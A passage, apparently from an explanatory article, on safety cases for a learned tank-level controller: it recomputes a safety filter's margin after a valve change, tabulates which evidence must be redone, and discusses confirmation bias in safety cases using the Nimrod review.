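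The filter assumes that the inflow falls steadily during a closure, which raises the level by 0.10 m from full inflow. With the new valve, the rise is 0.02 × 10 × 2/3 ≈ 0.133 m. A closure that starts at 1.80 m therefore peaks at 1.933 m instead of 1.90 m, and a command that arrives one second late would trip the tank. From half inflow, the new valve is better than the old one, with a rise of 1.7 cm instead of 2.5 cm. Engineers have to derive a new margin,

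b = 1.90 − h − 0.133·(q/0.02)³

and lower the threshold at full inflow to about 1.76 m. They also have to recalculate how quickly the filter must close the valve as b approaches zero.

The monitor that times the valve would not detect the problem, because the closing time is still 10 seconds. A test closure at a low level would reveal it if staff also measured how far the level rose. The 61508 Association lists a change to a valve's characteristic (the relation between its opening and its flow) as one that needs control. But if the design specification gives only the valve's size and pressure rating, the new valve satisfies it and counts as a replacement in kind under the US rule. The owner should therefore write the closing time and the characteristic into the specification from the start.

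| Evidence | New policy | New valve |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's proof | Still valid | Derive again |
| Proofs about the network's outputs | Repeat | Still valid |
| Tests of the policy and plant together | Repeat | Repeat with the new valve in the simulator |
| Demand rate | Estimate again | Estimate again |
| Trip setting of 1.95 m | Still valid | Still valid if the greatest inflow is unchanged |

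### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular answer. An owner who has already bought a learned controller will look for evidence that it is safe and may explain away evidence that it is not. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias and that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

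The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. People could make the same assumption about a learned controller after four years of trouble-free operation.

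Defenders reply that the remedy is independent challenge, such as the hidden tests in the York example or the outside review of DeepMind's case. But formal independence isn't enough, since the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser. The challenger needs time, access to the raw data and the authority to stop the project. Replacing the safety case with a checklist wouldn't solve the problem either, because people can fill in a checklist just as uncritically, and there is no accepted checklist for learned controllers.

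The tank's owner should also record counter-evidence in the safety case, including late commands, unexplained filter interventions and the weak basis for the figure of 0.025, with a reply to each. The owner should decide in advance what would disprove the main claims. If the true demand rate is 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one trip in the first year is about 10%, so a single trip proves little. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so after a second trip the owner should withdraw the learned controller until somebody has found out why the estimate was wrong.
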